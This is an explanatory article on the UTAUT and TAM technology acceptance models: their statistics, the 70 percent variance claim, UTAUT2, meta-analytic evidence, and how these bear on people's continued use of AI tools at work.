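# Technology acceptance models (UTAUT) and the use of AI tools after adoption

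## What technology acceptance models try to explain

The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, or UTAUT, is a model that four information systems researchers published in 2003 to predict whether people will adopt and use a new technology. Like other technology acceptance models, it explains a person's use of a system by what that person believes about it.

Technology acceptance models try to explain why many staff go on working as before after their organisation has installed a new system and trained them to use it. *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003), which introduced UTAUT, cites an estimate that about half of organisations' new capital investment since the 1980s had gone into information technology. These systems can't raise productivity if staff don't use them.

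Davis (1985) complained in his MIT doctoral thesis, *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems*, that designers tested how well people performed with prototypes but generally didn't ask whether anyone would choose to use them. Office workers mostly used such systems at their own discretion, so a fast and accurate program could still fail. Davis wanted a cheap early test of whether people would take up a system. Potential users would see a brief demonstration of a prototype and answer some questions, and their answers would be used to predict whether they would adopt it. The test didn't address whether using a system improved performance, though that was the point of buying one. Davis wrote that he was "leaving the use-performance issue aside for the moment".

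### From beliefs to intention to use

In all the acceptance models, a person's beliefs about using a system produce an intention to use it, and the intention leads to use. For example, a payroll clerk expects a new program to shorten the month-end rush, plans to use it, and then does. The models differ mainly in which beliefs they include.

The chain comes from the theory of reasoned action, a general theory of behavior that the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen worked out in the 1960s and 1970s. They treated intention as a weighted sum:

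intention = w₁ × attitude + w₂ × subjective norm

Attitude is how favorably the person feels about performing the behavior, which here means using the program. Feelings about the program itself predict any particular act much less well. Subjective norm is the person's impression of whether most people who matter to them think they should perform the behavior. Researchers estimate the weights of attitude and subjective norm from data and expect them to differ between situations.

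For each consequence that comes to mind, the formula for attitude multiplies how likely it seems by how good or bad it would be. Attitude is the sum of these products. An accountant might think a program has a 0.8 chance of saving time, which they value at +3, and a 0.5 chance of introducing errors, which they value at −2. Their attitude would be 2.4 − 1.0 = +1.4, which is mildly favorable.

Fishbein and Ajzen also described when intentions would predict behavior poorly. People who lack control over an act, because they don't have the skill or resources for it, will often not do what they intend. Delay also weakens prediction, since a longer wait between stating an intention and acting on it gives people more chances to change their minds. Ajzen's later theory of planned behavior addresses control by adding a third influence on intention, perceived behavioral control, which is the person's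 sense of how easy or hard the act would be. The theory has no comparable variable for delay. Bosnjak, Ajzen and Schmidt (2020), in *The Theory of Planned Behavior*, counted more than 4,200 papers that had used the theory empirically by April 2020.

Davis adapted Fishbein and Ajzen's general scheme to computers. They had researchers ask each new population which consequences came to mind, whereas Davis fixed two beliefs in advance and called the result the Technology Acceptance Model, or TAM. Perceived usefulness is the belief that using a system would improve one's job performance. Perceived ease of use is the belief that using it would take no physical or mental effort. Perceived ease of use also increases perceived usefulness, because someone who spends less time operating a system gets more done. Davis kept the two beliefs separate in the equations because a new feature can make a program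 both more useful and harder to operate, and a single summed score could then show no change.

In his 1985 version, the two beliefs influenced attitude, which directly influenced use, without intention or subjective norm in the model. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989) restored intention in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, which compared TAM with the theory of reasoned action. UTAUT later merged eight models: the three above, the motivational model, a hybrid of TAM and the theory of planned behavior, the model of PC utilization, innovation diffusion theory and social cognitive theory.

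### Reading the numbers

Most acceptance research uses surveys, and a reader who knows four statistical ideas can follow nearly all of it. The examples below are invented.

A *survey scale* turns a belief into a number. For example, an employee rates three statements, such as "This tool helps me finish my work faster", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). She answers 6, 5 and 7, so her usefulness score is the average, 6. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) built a six-statement scale for each of two beliefs, usefulness and ease of use, and tested the scales on 152 users of four programs. Their reliability, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the answers to the separate statements agree, was very high, at 0.98 for usefulness and 0.94 for ease of use. High reliability doesn't mean the belief is correct,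 because an employee can be consistently wrong about whether a program helps her.

Davis then correlated the scores with use. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two measures have no straight-line relation and 1 means that they rise together in a perfect straight line. Usefulness correlated 0.63 with current use in one study and 0.85 with future use in the other. For ease of use, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.59. But people reported their own current use and predicted their own future use, so the 0.85 relates each person's rating of usefulness to that same person's prediction of use.

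A *standardised coefficient* measures how strongly one predictor is related to the outcome when the others are held fixed. Its unit is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of people's scores from the average. Suppose that in one firm the standard deviation is 1.2 points for usefulness and 1.5 points for intention, and usefulness has a coefficient of 0.5. If two employees find the tool equally easy to use but one scores 1.2 points higher on usefulness, the model predicts that her intention is half a standard deviation higher, or 0.75 points.

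*Variance explained*, written R², is the share of the differences in an outcome that a model accounts for. Suppose five employees use a tool for 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 hours a week. Guessing the average, 6, for everyone gives errors of 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 hours, and the squares of those errors add up to 40. A model based on the employees' beliefs predicts 3, 7, 6, 5 and 9 hours, and its squared errors add up to 20. The model halves the total squared error, so R² is 0.5, or 50 percent, even though its predictions for two of the five people are off by three hours each.

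With a single predictor, R² is the correlation squared. Davis and colleagues gave 107 students a one-hour introduction to a word processor, asked whether they intended to use it, and measured their use 14 weeks later. The correlation was 0.35, so first intentions accounted for about 12 percent of the differences in later use. At the end of the 14 weeks, the correlation between intention and use was 0.63, which accounts for about 40 percent. This second figure is less of a forecast, because the students had by then been using or ignoring the program for a term. The lower correlation for first intentions fits Fishbein and Ajzen's warning about delay.

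Models are better at explaining intention than at forecasting use, and many of the headline percentages refer to intention. In the same student data, TAM explained 47 percent of the variance in intention at the start and 51 percent at the end, against 32 and 26 percent for the theory of reasoned action. *Predicting User Intentions* (Mathieson, 1991) compared TAM with the theory of planned behavior among 262 students choosing between a spreadsheet and a calculator. TAM explained slightly more of the variance in intention, 70 percent against 62. In a 1995 comparison by Taylor and Todd with 786 students, the theory of planned behavior explained more, 57 percent against 52. Differences this small are weak evidence that either model is better. Mathieson's more lasting point was that TAM is easier to apply but gives only very general information. A developer can learn from it that people find a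 system useless, but not what to fix.

A *moderator* changes how strongly one factor affects another. Suppose each extra point on ease of use predicts an extra half point of intention among new users, but no change among people with a year's practice. Experience then moderates the effect of ease of use. Venkatesh and colleagues found a similar pattern at two firms, where they followed 119 employees who were free to use a new system or not. The standardised coefficients on intention were 0.55 for usefulness and 0.22 for ease of use just after training, 0.60 and 0.03 after a month of use, and 0.61 and 0.05 after three months. TAM's R² hardly changed (38, 36 and 37 percent), although ease of use, one of the model's two beliefs, contributed little after the first measurement.

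### Differences between people and changes in one person

Each of those percentages describes how employees differed from one another on a given date. Managers usually also want to know why a particular person's use goes up or down over the months. Here are three invented users, surveyed twice.

| | Usefulness score, month 1 | Hours a week, month 1 | Usefulness score, month 6 | Hours a week, month 6 |
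|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Chloe | 6 | 9 | 7 | 8 |

In both months in the table, people who rated the tool two points more useful used it three hours more per week, and usefulness explains 100 percent of the variance in use. Between the two months, however, everyone's rating rose by one point and everyone's use fell by an hour. Perhaps they got quicker, or learned which tasks the tool does badly and stopped trying it on those. The differences between people perfectly predict who uses the tool more, but they predict the wrong direction of change when someone's opinion improves. A manager who relied on them would expect a campaign that raised everyone's rating by one point to add an hour and a half of use per person each week.

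Such reversals also occur outside invented tables. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, give the example of speed and accuracy. Faster people are generally more accurate, yet any one person who hurries tends to make more mistakes. A pattern across a group is only sure to hold for its members when the data are ergodic, which means roughly that a snapshot of many people looks like a long record of any one of them. Kievit and colleagues consider that requirement very strict and unlikely to hold in many data sets. *Psychometric network models from time-series and panel data* shows mathematically that a one-off survey mixes stable differences between people with temporary changes within them, and that no analysis of that survey alone can separate the two.

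This is a particular problem for acceptance research because its underlying theory says that when a person's beliefs change, her attitude and intention will follow, but most tests of the theory compare different people. Health psychology has the same mismatch. According to *Beyond the cross‐section*, its research on the gap between intention and behavior has mostly compared people with one another, and so has treated intention as fixed when it fluctuates a good deal within the same person.

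Acceptance models may still be right about change, since the pattern within people may well match the pattern between them. Checking this requires surveying the same people more than once and keeping track of each person's answers in the analysis. Venkatesh and colleagues surveyed the same employees three times, which most earlier studies had not done. In one analysis, however, they pooled the answers of 215 people into 645 observations, and they acknowledged the repeated measures as a limitation. Pooling the six observations in the table above gives an R² of 77 percent and a strong positive slope, but doesn't show that everyone's use went down.

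Studies of AI tools differ in how well they measure change in individuals. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) surveyed staff of a research organisation at two dates about Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, and compared the averages with a test that treats the two rounds as separate groups. This test can detect a shift in the average, but the average could have stayed the same even if half the staff had come to like the tool more and half had come to like it less. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) came closer to measuring individual change in an eight-week Copilot pilot at a US state transportation department. It sorted employees into types such as "Champions" and "Skeptics" and counted how many moved from one type to another, though some of those moves involved very few people.

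### Adoption and what comes after it

Change over time also means that "use" covers several different things. An analyst signs up for an AI assistant in January, which is *adoption*. In June she still opens it most days, which is *continuance*. By then she may also have gone from polishing emails with it to checking her spreadsheets, which is *deeper use*. If she gives it up in October, that is *abandonment*. Post-adoption use covers everything after January. A count of her hours could miss the move to spreadsheets, and a survey in March would be too early to show that she stopped using the assistant.

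Some older evidence suggests that people's reasons for adopting a system differ from their reasons for continuing to use it. Karahanna, Straub and Chervany compared potential adopters with established users in 1999. According to a summary by Venkatesh and colleagues, five things predicted adoption: the advantage over the old way of working, ease of use, the chance to try the system out, results that one could point to, and seeing others use it. Only the first of these also predicted continued use, along with the effect on one's image, which had not predicted adoption. This too is a comparison between different people, so it can't show that anyone's reasons changed. Most tests of the acceptance models also blur the two stages, because they took place well after people had accepted or rejected the system, when use had become routine and respondents were recalling their first reactions. Bhattacherjee's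 expectation-confirmation model of 2001 was designed to explain continued use and gave satisfaction a central place.

The same person can also be at different stages with the same technology. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), which interviewed a panel of museum practitioners in four yearly rounds, notes that someone may resist AI-generated material for visitors while using generative AI heavily in private production work. A single acceptance score for that person would not describe either attitude.

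"AI tools" here means four kinds of software. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude respond to whatever the user types. Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot write and revise programs, and office assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot work inside documents, spreadsheets and email. Agents take a goal and carry out the steps themselves, so hours of use are a poor measure because the user may be elsewhere while the agent works. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* recommends using logs alongside survey answers to study the office assistant in its pilot. The logs would record how many prompts people send, for which tasks, and how often they check or correct the output.

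## How UTAUT predicts intention and use

UTAUT covers adoption and the first few months of use. It uses three beliefs about a system to predict a person's intention to use it. It then uses that intention and a fourth belief to predict how much they use it. To choose the four beliefs, Venkatesh and colleagues tested all eight older models on the same employees. The models had 32 variables in total, many of them near-duplicates. In six of the models, the strongest predictor of intention was some version of the belief that the system helps people do their jobs. In the other two, the theory of reasoned action and the theory of planned behavior, it was attitude.

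### Four beliefs and two equations

*Performance expectancy* is how strongly a person believes using the system will help them do their job better. *Effort expectancy* is how easy they think the system is to use. *Social influence* is how strongly they think people who matter to them believe they should use it. *Facilitating conditions* are the organisational and technical support they believe they have for using it.

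| Belief | A statement from the 2003 survey | Predicts | Older variables that it combines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | "Using the system increases my productivity." | Intention | Perceived usefulness, extrinsic motivation, job-fit, relative advantage, outcome expectations |
| Effort expectancy | "I would find the system easy to use." | Intention | Perceived ease of use, complexity |
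| Social influence | "People who are important to me think that I should use the system." | Intention | Subjective norm, social factors, image |
| Facilitating conditions | "I have the resources necessary to use the system." | Use | Perceived behavioral control, facilitating conditions, compatibility |

Employees rated four statements for each belief on a seven-point scale. Some statements are broader than the labels suggest. Those for performance expectancy include the chance of getting a raise, and those for facilitating conditions include having the necessary knowledge. Venkatesh and colleagues kept the statements most closely tied to the rest of their scale, which makes a scale consistent but can leave out part of what it should measure. For example, they kept none of the statements about job-fit. They described the measures as preliminary for this reason.

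Without the moderators, the model comes down to two equations:

intention = b₁ × performance expectancy + b₂ × effort expectancy + b₃ × social influence

use = c₁ × intention + c₂ × facilitating conditions

The first three beliefs affect use only through intention. If two colleagues have the same intention and the same support, UTAUT predicts the same amount of use for both, even if one finds the system far more useful.

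UTAUT has no path from facilitating conditions to intention because effort expectancy already covers their effect. Someone with a helpful support desk, for example, will usually find a system easier to use. In the older models, perceived behavioral control predicted intention just after training when ease of use wasn't in the equation, but facilitating conditions had no effect on intention in a model that also measured how complex people found the system. Poor support can still hinder someone who fully intends to use a tool. An analyst may plan to use an AI assistant every day and then find that her firm's security settings stop it from opening client files.

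### Tests at six workplaces

Venkatesh and colleagues first collected data from 215 employees at four organisations that were each introducing a new system. An entertainment company offered its product developers a tool for online meetings, and a telecommunications company offered staff a database of industry standards. Use was voluntary at both companies. A bank required analysts to use a program for evaluating accounts, and a public agency required its accountants to use new bookkeeping software.

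The employees filled in a questionnaire right after training, then again one month and three months after the system went live. Over six months, the systems recorded how long each person used them. They logged people out after 5 to 15 minutes without activity, so little idle time counted as use. These records are better evidence than the self-reports Davis relied on in 1989.

Each questionnaire served to predict use in the period that followed it. Intention after training predicted use during the next month, and intention at three months predicted use up to six months. The standardised coefficient of intention on use was 0.61, 0.60 and 0.58 in the three periods. Facilitating conditions made no clear difference until the last period, when their coefficient was 0.18. In a similar test that separated voluntary from compulsory systems, intention predicted use about equally well in both, presumably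 because employees who had to use a system could still use it a lot or a little.

The researchers then repeated the study with 133 employees at two more organisations. At a financial services firm, 80 analysts could choose whether to use a new research tool. At an electronics retailer, 53 customer service staff had to use a program for managing service contracts. The results were very close to those of the first study.

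### How gender, age, experience and choice change the weights

UTAUT's weights depend on four moderators: gender, age, experience (the time since training) and voluntariness (whether the employee may choose not to use the system).

| Path | Venkatesh and colleagues found it stronger for |
|---|---|
| Performance expectancy to intention | Men and younger workers |
| Effort expectancy to intention | Women, older workers and people new to the system |
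| Social influence to intention | Women, older workers and people new to the system, when use is compulsory |
| Facilitating conditions to use | Older workers, increasingly as they gain experience |
| Intention to use | No moderator |

The printed hypothesis about effort expectancy names younger women, but the argument before it and the results after it both concern older women.

Venkatesh and colleagues based their explanations for these differences on earlier studies. These had found that men focus more on tasks, women pay more attention to other people's opinions, younger workers care more about rewards such as pay, and older workers have more trouble with complex information on a screen. The researchers suspected that the differences between men and women came from gender roles rather than biology, and hoped these differences would fade as a generation that had grown up with computers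 got older.

Their test of the theory of reasoned action shows the effect of voluntariness. Where use was compulsory, subjective norm had a coefficient on intention of 0.20 after training, 0.21 after a month and 0.05 after three months. Where use was voluntary, the coefficient never rose above 0.08. They argue that people comply with others' wishes when those others can reward or punish them, especially before they have formed their own view. After three months, users have their own experience of the system to go on, so others' wishes influence them less.

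The moderators also act in combination, which UTAUT's equations represent with *interaction terms* that multiply several variables together. The term for performance expectancy multiplies it by gender and age, so the difference in its effect between men and women can vary with age. The term for social influence multiplies it by gender, age, voluntariness and experience.

Estimating a term like that requires enough people in every combination of characteristics. If the 215 employees in the first study had been spread evenly over two genders, two age groups and two kinds of system, each group would have had about 27 people, and real groups are seldom so even. Venkatesh and colleagues recommended a further study with adequate numbers in all 24 groups that result from adding three levels of experience. The detailed claims, such as those about older women who are new to a compulsory system, therefore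 have much less evidence behind them than the general finding that performance expectancy predicts intention.

### Why UTAUT leaves out attitude

UTAUT leaves out attitude, one of the two variables in Fishbein and Ajzen's formula for intention. The case for dropping it comes from comparing the older models. In the theory of reasoned action, where the only other variable is subjective norm, attitude had a coefficient of 0.55 on intention among the voluntary users just after training. In the hybrid of TAM and the theory of planned behavior, which also includes perceived usefulness, the coefficient was 0.04 for attitude and 0.56 for usefulness.

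Venkatesh and colleagues concluded that the link between attitude and intention was spurious. People who expect a system to help them tend to like the idea of using it and plan to use it, but liking the idea doesn't help predict intention once usefulness is held fixed. Venkatesh and colleagues dropped self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to use the system) and computer anxiety for similar reasons, since both seem to affect intention through effort expectancy.

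Enjoyment doesn't fit this account so well. The motivational model predicts intention from extrinsic motivation, which the researchers measured with the same statements as perceived usefulness, and from intrinsic motivation, which is enjoyment of using the system. They counted intrinsic motivation as a form of attitude. Yet among voluntary users, its coefficient was 0.22 to 0.24 in all three surveys, with usefulness held fixed. They suggested that enjoyment works by making a system seem easier to use, but ease of use had almost no effect on these employees' intentions after the first month, so it is unlikely to explain enjoyment's steady effect.

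In the test of the combined model, attitude had no significant effect once performance and effort expectancy were included. The attitude scale contained the statement "Working with the system is fun." The researchers calculated that this test had a better than 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a small one, so they could easily have missed a small effect of attitude. Dwivedi, Rana and colleagues (2017) combined the results of 162 studies and found attitude central to both intention and use.

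### Where the 70 percent comes from

The best-known claim about UTAUT is that it explains 70 percent of the variance in intention. Venkatesh and colleagues thought this was so high that research might be nearing the practical limit of how well it can explain people's decisions about using technology. The figure comes from one version of the analysis. The table reports adjusted R², which subtracts an allowance for the number of predictors because ordinary R² can't fall when a researcher adds a predictor, even a worthless one.

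| Adjusted R² | Each survey separately (both studies) | Three surveys pooled, first study | Three surveys pooled, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention, without interactions | 35–38% | 27% | 30% |
| Intention, with interactions | 45–48% | 69% | 70% |
| Use, without interactions | 35–38% | 37% | 36% |
| Use, with interactions | 38–41% | 47% | 48% |

The researchers reached 69 and 70 percent by treating each person's three sets of answers as separate observations and adding more than 30 interaction terms. Without those terms, the pooled model explains 27 to 30 percent of the variance in intention. This is less than the model explains in any single survey, because one set of weights has to fit all three surveys.

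The interactions also account for most of UTAUT's lead over the older models. Without moderators, UTAUT's ordinary R² for intention in the first study was 40 to 42 percent in the separate surveys, compared with 36 to 41 percent for TAM among the same employees. A researcher who uses UTAUT's four beliefs and ignores the moderators should therefore expect to explain about as much of the variance in intention as with TAM. Venkatesh, Thong and Xu (2012), in *Consumer Acceptance and Use of Information Technology*, reviewed more than 500 articles that cited UTAUT and found that most studies using the model tested only part of it, often without the moderators. The 70 percent figure doesn't apply to those studies.

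The jump from under 50 percent in the separate surveys to about 70 percent in the pooled data is hard to explain. Pooling allows experience to act as a moderator, which Venkatesh and colleagues gave as the reason for a higher R² in an extended version of TAM. But all the employees in a given survey had the same level of experience, and a model fitted to that survey alone already has the best weights for that level. Adding experience to a pooled model therefore can't improve the fit within any survey. It can only help account for changes in average intention between surveys, and those changes were small (the averages were 4.07, 4.19 and 4.24 on the seven-point scale).

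In the first study, an ordinary regression on the same scores could therefore give a pooled R² of no more than about 51 percent before adjustment, but the published figure is 77 percent. Venkatesh and colleagues used partial least squares, which recalculates how much each survey statement counts towards a person's score in every analysis. The scores in the pooled analysis therefore differed from those in the separate ones, which may account for part of the gap. The separate surveys are a safer guide to how well UTAUT predicts intention.

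Pooling repeated answers also needs caution because one person's answers aren't independent. Suppose an accountant is keen on the new system because a friend helped build it. UTAUT has no variable for that, so it will probably underestimate her intention in all three surveys. Treating her answers as if they came from three people counts the same quirk as three independent pieces of evidence, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

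The researchers ran two checks for this problem. First, they tested whether the model's errors for the same people were correlated across surveys. In the first study the correlations were between 0.06 and 0.10, too small to be statistically significant. Second, they drew 50 random subsamples that included each person only once, and found the same pattern of effects. Both checks support their claims about which effects are significant, but don't explain the jump in R², since the researchers gave no R² for the subsamples.

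### What the model predicts about the first months

A hypothetical employee shows how UTAUT's predictions change with time. She finds the system easier to use but less helpful than her colleagues do, scoring one standard deviation above average on effort expectancy and one below on performance expectancy. She is average in every other way. In the first study's model without interactions, the coefficient for performance expectancy rose from 0.46 after training to 0.59 after three months, while the coefficient for effort expectancy fell from 0.20 to 0.09.

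After training: −0.46 + 0.20 = −0.26

After three months: −0.59 + 0.09 = −0.50

Her predicted intention is about a quarter of a standard deviation below average after training and half a standard deviation below after three months. At first, the system's ease of use partly makes up for its limited usefulness, but later it hardly does.

Her predicted intention to use the system is 3.7 on the seven-point scale in both surveys (4.07 − 0.37 after training and 4.24 − 0.54 after three months). Measured in standard deviations, she is now further below her colleagues' average because that average rose from 4.07 to 4.24 and the standard deviation shrank from 1.44 points to 1.07.

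Changes in spread also make it harder to tell how much the weights changed. After three months, the average rating for ease had risen from 4.56 to 5.88, and its standard deviation had fallen from 1.40 to 0.62. When nearly everyone finds a system easy, ease ratings vary too little to explain much of the difference between those who plan to use it and those who don't. With the weights converted into points, a one-point difference in ease went with a difference in intention of roughly 0.21 after training, 0.10 after a month and 0.16 after three months. For performance expectancy the figures were 0.59, 0.50 and 0.54, so its apparent growth in importance disappears.

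The second study gives better evidence that ease of use becomes less important over time. The spread of its ease ratings hardly changed in the first month, but the coefficient of effort expectancy fell from 0.22 to 0.06. Other research that Venkatesh and colleagues cite also found that ease matters most at the start, when learning to operate a system is an obstacle.

UTAUT thus addresses how the weights of beliefs change, but not how the beliefs themselves change. In the first study, average performance expectancy was 5.12 after training, 4.71 after a month and 4.88 after three months. The model does not predict this drop and partial recovery. The average for facilitating conditions also fell, from 4.17 to 3.79 to 3.50, so employees felt less well supported over time.

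The meaning of the answers had also changed. The statements were in the future tense after training, because employees had yet to use the system in their work, and in the present tense in the later surveys. The fall from 5.12 to 4.71 may therefore show that many employees found the system less helpful than they had expected. But UTAUT uses the same variable for employees' expectations after training and their judgments after a month's work, and it has no path from use back to belief, so it can't predict who will be disappointed or whether the disappointment will last.

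Venkatesh and colleagues noted then-recent evidence that people may keep using a system out of routine, without deliberating, and suggested adding habit to the model. They also suggested measuring what people expect to do as well as what they intend to do, because someone may foresee that their plans will change. One of their three statements about intention was already a prediction, beginning "I predict I would use the system". Like Mathieson, they thought acceptance models gave designers little guidance.

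They also acknowledged that researchers had hardly studied the question Davis set aside in 1985, whether acceptance leads to better results for individuals or organisations. They wrote that people often assumed it did, but that this "remains to be tested," and they proposed checking whether systems that staff like and use heavily also succeed from the organisation's point of view. In UTAUT, use is the final outcome, so an employee who spends an hour a day on a program that slows her down counts as a success.

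### UTAUT2: fun, price and habit

Venkatesh, Thong and Xu (2012) adapted UTAUT to consumers, who choose and pay for technology themselves. Their version, UTAUT2, adds three variables. *Hedonic motivation* is the pleasure of using the technology ("Using mobile Internet is fun"). *Price value* is how the benefits compare with the monetary cost ("Mobile Internet is reasonably priced"). *Habit* is the learned tendency to use the technology automatically ("The use of mobile Internet has become a habit for me").

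Hedonic motivation brings back part of what UTAUT had excluded, since the 2003 attitude scale included a nearly identical statement about fun. Price value applies when people pay for software themselves, which employees rarely do for the software they use at work. For example, someone deciding whether to renew a chat assistant subscription has to weigh the monthly fee.

In UTAUT2, hedonic motivation and price value predict intention, while habit predicts both intention and use. The model can therefore explain why a commuter opens her email on the train without having planned to. Adding habit changes the model more than adding another belief would, because in the original UTAUT, use results mainly from a conscious plan.

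Venkatesh and colleagues also changed some of the old paths. They dropped voluntariness, since consumers choose whether to use a product. Experience now weakens the path from intention to use, on the theory that routine replaces planning. Facilitating conditions now predict intention as well as use, because consumers have different phones, connection speeds and people to ask for help, while employees within one firm have much the same training and support.

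The researchers tested UTAUT2 by surveying people in Hong Kong about mobile internet. They recruited them through a banner on a web portal for government services. The first survey drew 4,127 valid responses, and four months later 2,220 of these people answered a second survey about their use. Removing those with no experience of mobile internet left 1,512 people, with an average age of about 31.

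| R² in the 2012 study | UTAUT, without interactions | UTAUT, with interactions | UTAUT2, without interactions | UTAUT2, with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | 35% | 56% | 44% | 74% |
| Use | 26% | 40% | 35% | 52% |

When interactions are included, UTAUT2 raised R² from 56 to 74 percent for intention and from 40 to 52 percent for use. Without them, it adds nine percentage points for each outcome, reaching 44 percent for intention and 35 percent for use, which still leaves more than half the variance unexplained. As in 2003, much of the variance explained by the full model depends on differences between groups defined by age, gender and experience. Fun mattered most to younger men who were new to mobile internet, price to older women, and habit to older men with long experience.

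Adding the new variables also lowers the coefficient of performance expectancy on intention, from 0.44 in UTAUT to 0.21 in UTAUT2 in the versions without interactions. Habit has a coefficient of 0.32, hedonic motivation 0.23 and price value 0.14. For these consumers, usefulness was one of several considerations, whereas it had been the dominant one at work. For predicting use, intention has a coefficient of 0.33 and habit 0.24, although habit's simple correlation with use four months later (0.49) was slightly higher than intention's (0.42).

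Some of the link between habit and intention may come from the wording. The habit scale includes "I must use mobile Internet," and the intention scale includes "I will always try to use mobile Internet in my daily life." People answered both in the same survey, and those who agree with one are likely to agree with the other. The link between habit and later use is harder to dismiss, because use was measured four months after habit. But the first survey didn't record how much people were already using mobile internet. Heavy users may have called their use a habit and then kept using it heavily, in which case the habit scale mostly measures past use.

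The measure of use was also weaker than in 2003. The researchers relied on people's own reports instead of system records, asking how often they used six services: text messages, picture messages, ringtone and logo downloads, Java games, web browsing and mobile email. The score therefore reflects variety as well as frequency, so someone who spent hours a day reading websites but used none of the other services would get a low score.

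The 2012 study is about continuance, although "acceptance" is in its title. Its participants had been using mobile internet for two years on average, and the statements about intention concerned whether they planned to *continue*. The study is therefore closer than the 2003 one to the situation of someone who has had an AI assistant for a year. But it measured each belief only once, so it can't show how fun, perceived value or habit had changed over those two years. Because the researchers analysed only people with experience of mobile internet, they also couldn't test whether the same variables lead people to start using it.

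## How well UTAUT's predictions have held up

Venkatesh and colleagues tested UTAUT at six workplaces and UTAUT2 on visitors to one web portal in Hong Kong. Other researchers have since applied the two models in many areas, including mobile banking, medical records and online teaching. A *meta-analysis* pools such studies by averaging their results, giving more weight to larger samples. In 2022, Blut, Chong and colleagues, including Venkatesh, published *Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)*, which pooled 1,935 independent samples with 737,112 users in 77 countries. None of the earlier UTAUT meta-analyses they discuss covered more than 162 studies. Blut and colleagues concluded that the theory is less robust than people often assume.

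### Strong links with intention, weaker ones with use

| Pair of variables | Samples | Average correlation | Range covering 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy and intention | 907 | 0.64 | 0.39 to 0.89 |
| Effort expectancy and intention | 781 | 0.51 | 0.24 to 0.78 |
| Social influence and intention | 603 | 0.43 | 0.17 to 0.68 |
| Habit and intention | 43 | 0.66 | 0.43 to 0.89 |
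| Performance expectancy and use | 303 | 0.46 | 0.17 to 0.75 |
| Facilitating conditions and use | 158 | 0.37 | 0.11 to 0.63 |
| Habit and use | 24 | 0.56 | 0.32 to 0.81 |
| Intention and use | 192 | 0.50 | 0.17 to 0.83 |

Among UTAUT's original beliefs, performance expectancy has the strongest link with intention, as it did in 2003. But researchers have tested what predicts intention far more often than what predicts use. They have tested the link between performance expectancy and intention in three times as many samples as the link between performance expectancy and use, and only about a tenth of all the samples test the link between intention and use. Most of the published evidence for UTAUT therefore supports the claim that people who find a technology useful say they will use it.

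A correlation of 0.50 between intention and use means that intention accounts for 25 percent of the variation in use between people. Suppose a firm ranks its staff by how strongly they intend to use a new system, and later by how much they use it. If both measures follow bell curves, about 67 percent of the people in the top half for intention will also be in the top half for use. If intention and use were unrelated, the figure would be 50 percent.

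The raw survey scores predict a little less well than this. Random error in people's answers weakens correlations, so Blut and colleagues divided each correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. This estimates what the correlation would be if both scales were free of random error. The 162 studies pooled by Dwivedi and colleagues had average reliabilities of 0.89 for intention and 0.86 for use. With those values, a corrected correlation of 0.50 corresponds to 0.44 in the raw scores, which explains 19 percent of the variance. The correction makes sense for testing the theory, but a manager forecasting use has only the raw scores.

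The table's last column gives *credibility intervals*, which estimate how much the true correlation differs between settings once chance variation has been removed. These intervals are wide. For intention and use, the range is 0.17 to 0.83, so intention might account for 3 percent of the variance in use in one setting and 69 percent in another. In the example of the ranked staff, the 67 percent could be anywhere from 55 to 81 percent. The average correlation is fairly certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.54, but it combines very different situations. Sampling error and similar statistical causes account for only about 4 percent of the variation between studies.

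The type of technology explains only a little of the variation across studies in how well intention predicts use. The correlation between intention and use was 0.55 for internet technologies and 0.39 for others, and it was 0.63 for systems that handle financial transactions and 0.48 for the rest. Within the internet group alone, correlations still ranged from 0.22 to 0.88.

The averages may also be somewhat too high, because journals tend to publish strong results. Blut and colleagues emailed 1,258 researchers to ask for unpublished data, but only 17 of the 1,451 works in their final sample were unpublished studies. They also calculated how many additional studies averaging no effect would make each result barely significant. For the link between performance expectancy and intention, it would take more than 26 million. This rules out a true average of zero but does little to show whether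 the average should be 0.64 or 0.54.

### How much the original beliefs explain

Both research teams also used their averaged correlations to fit models that include all the predictors at once. The table gives the variance explained without the moderators. The third row comes from applying UTAUT's two equations to Blut and colleagues' correlations and is not a published result.

| Model | Intention | Use |
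|---|---|---|
| Original UTAUT, Dwivedi and colleagues | 38% | 21% |
| UTAUT with attitude, Dwivedi and colleagues | 45% | 27% |
| Original UTAUT, from Blut and colleagues' correlations | 46% | 29% |
| UTAUT2, Blut and colleagues | 63% | 36% |
| Revised theory, Blut and colleagues | 74% | 47% |

The original beliefs explain between 38 and 46 percent of the variance in intention, about the same as in the separate surveys of 2003. But the 70 percent figure still circulates. Sadiq, Elias and Mohamed (2026), in *The Meta-analysis based Modified Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology*, cite it as evidence of UTAUT's explanatory power.

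The pooled data also provide a test of UTAUT's claim that performance expectancy affects use only through intention. If that were true, the other correlations in Blut and colleagues' data would imply a correlation of about 0.35 between performance expectancy and use, but the actual average is 0.46. The gap is similar in Dwivedi and colleagues' data, where the implied correlation is 0.27 and the actual one is 0.39. People who find a system useful evidently report using it more than their stated intentions would suggest. Habit or attitude might explain this, as might the fact that many of them rated the system's usefulness and their own use on the same form.

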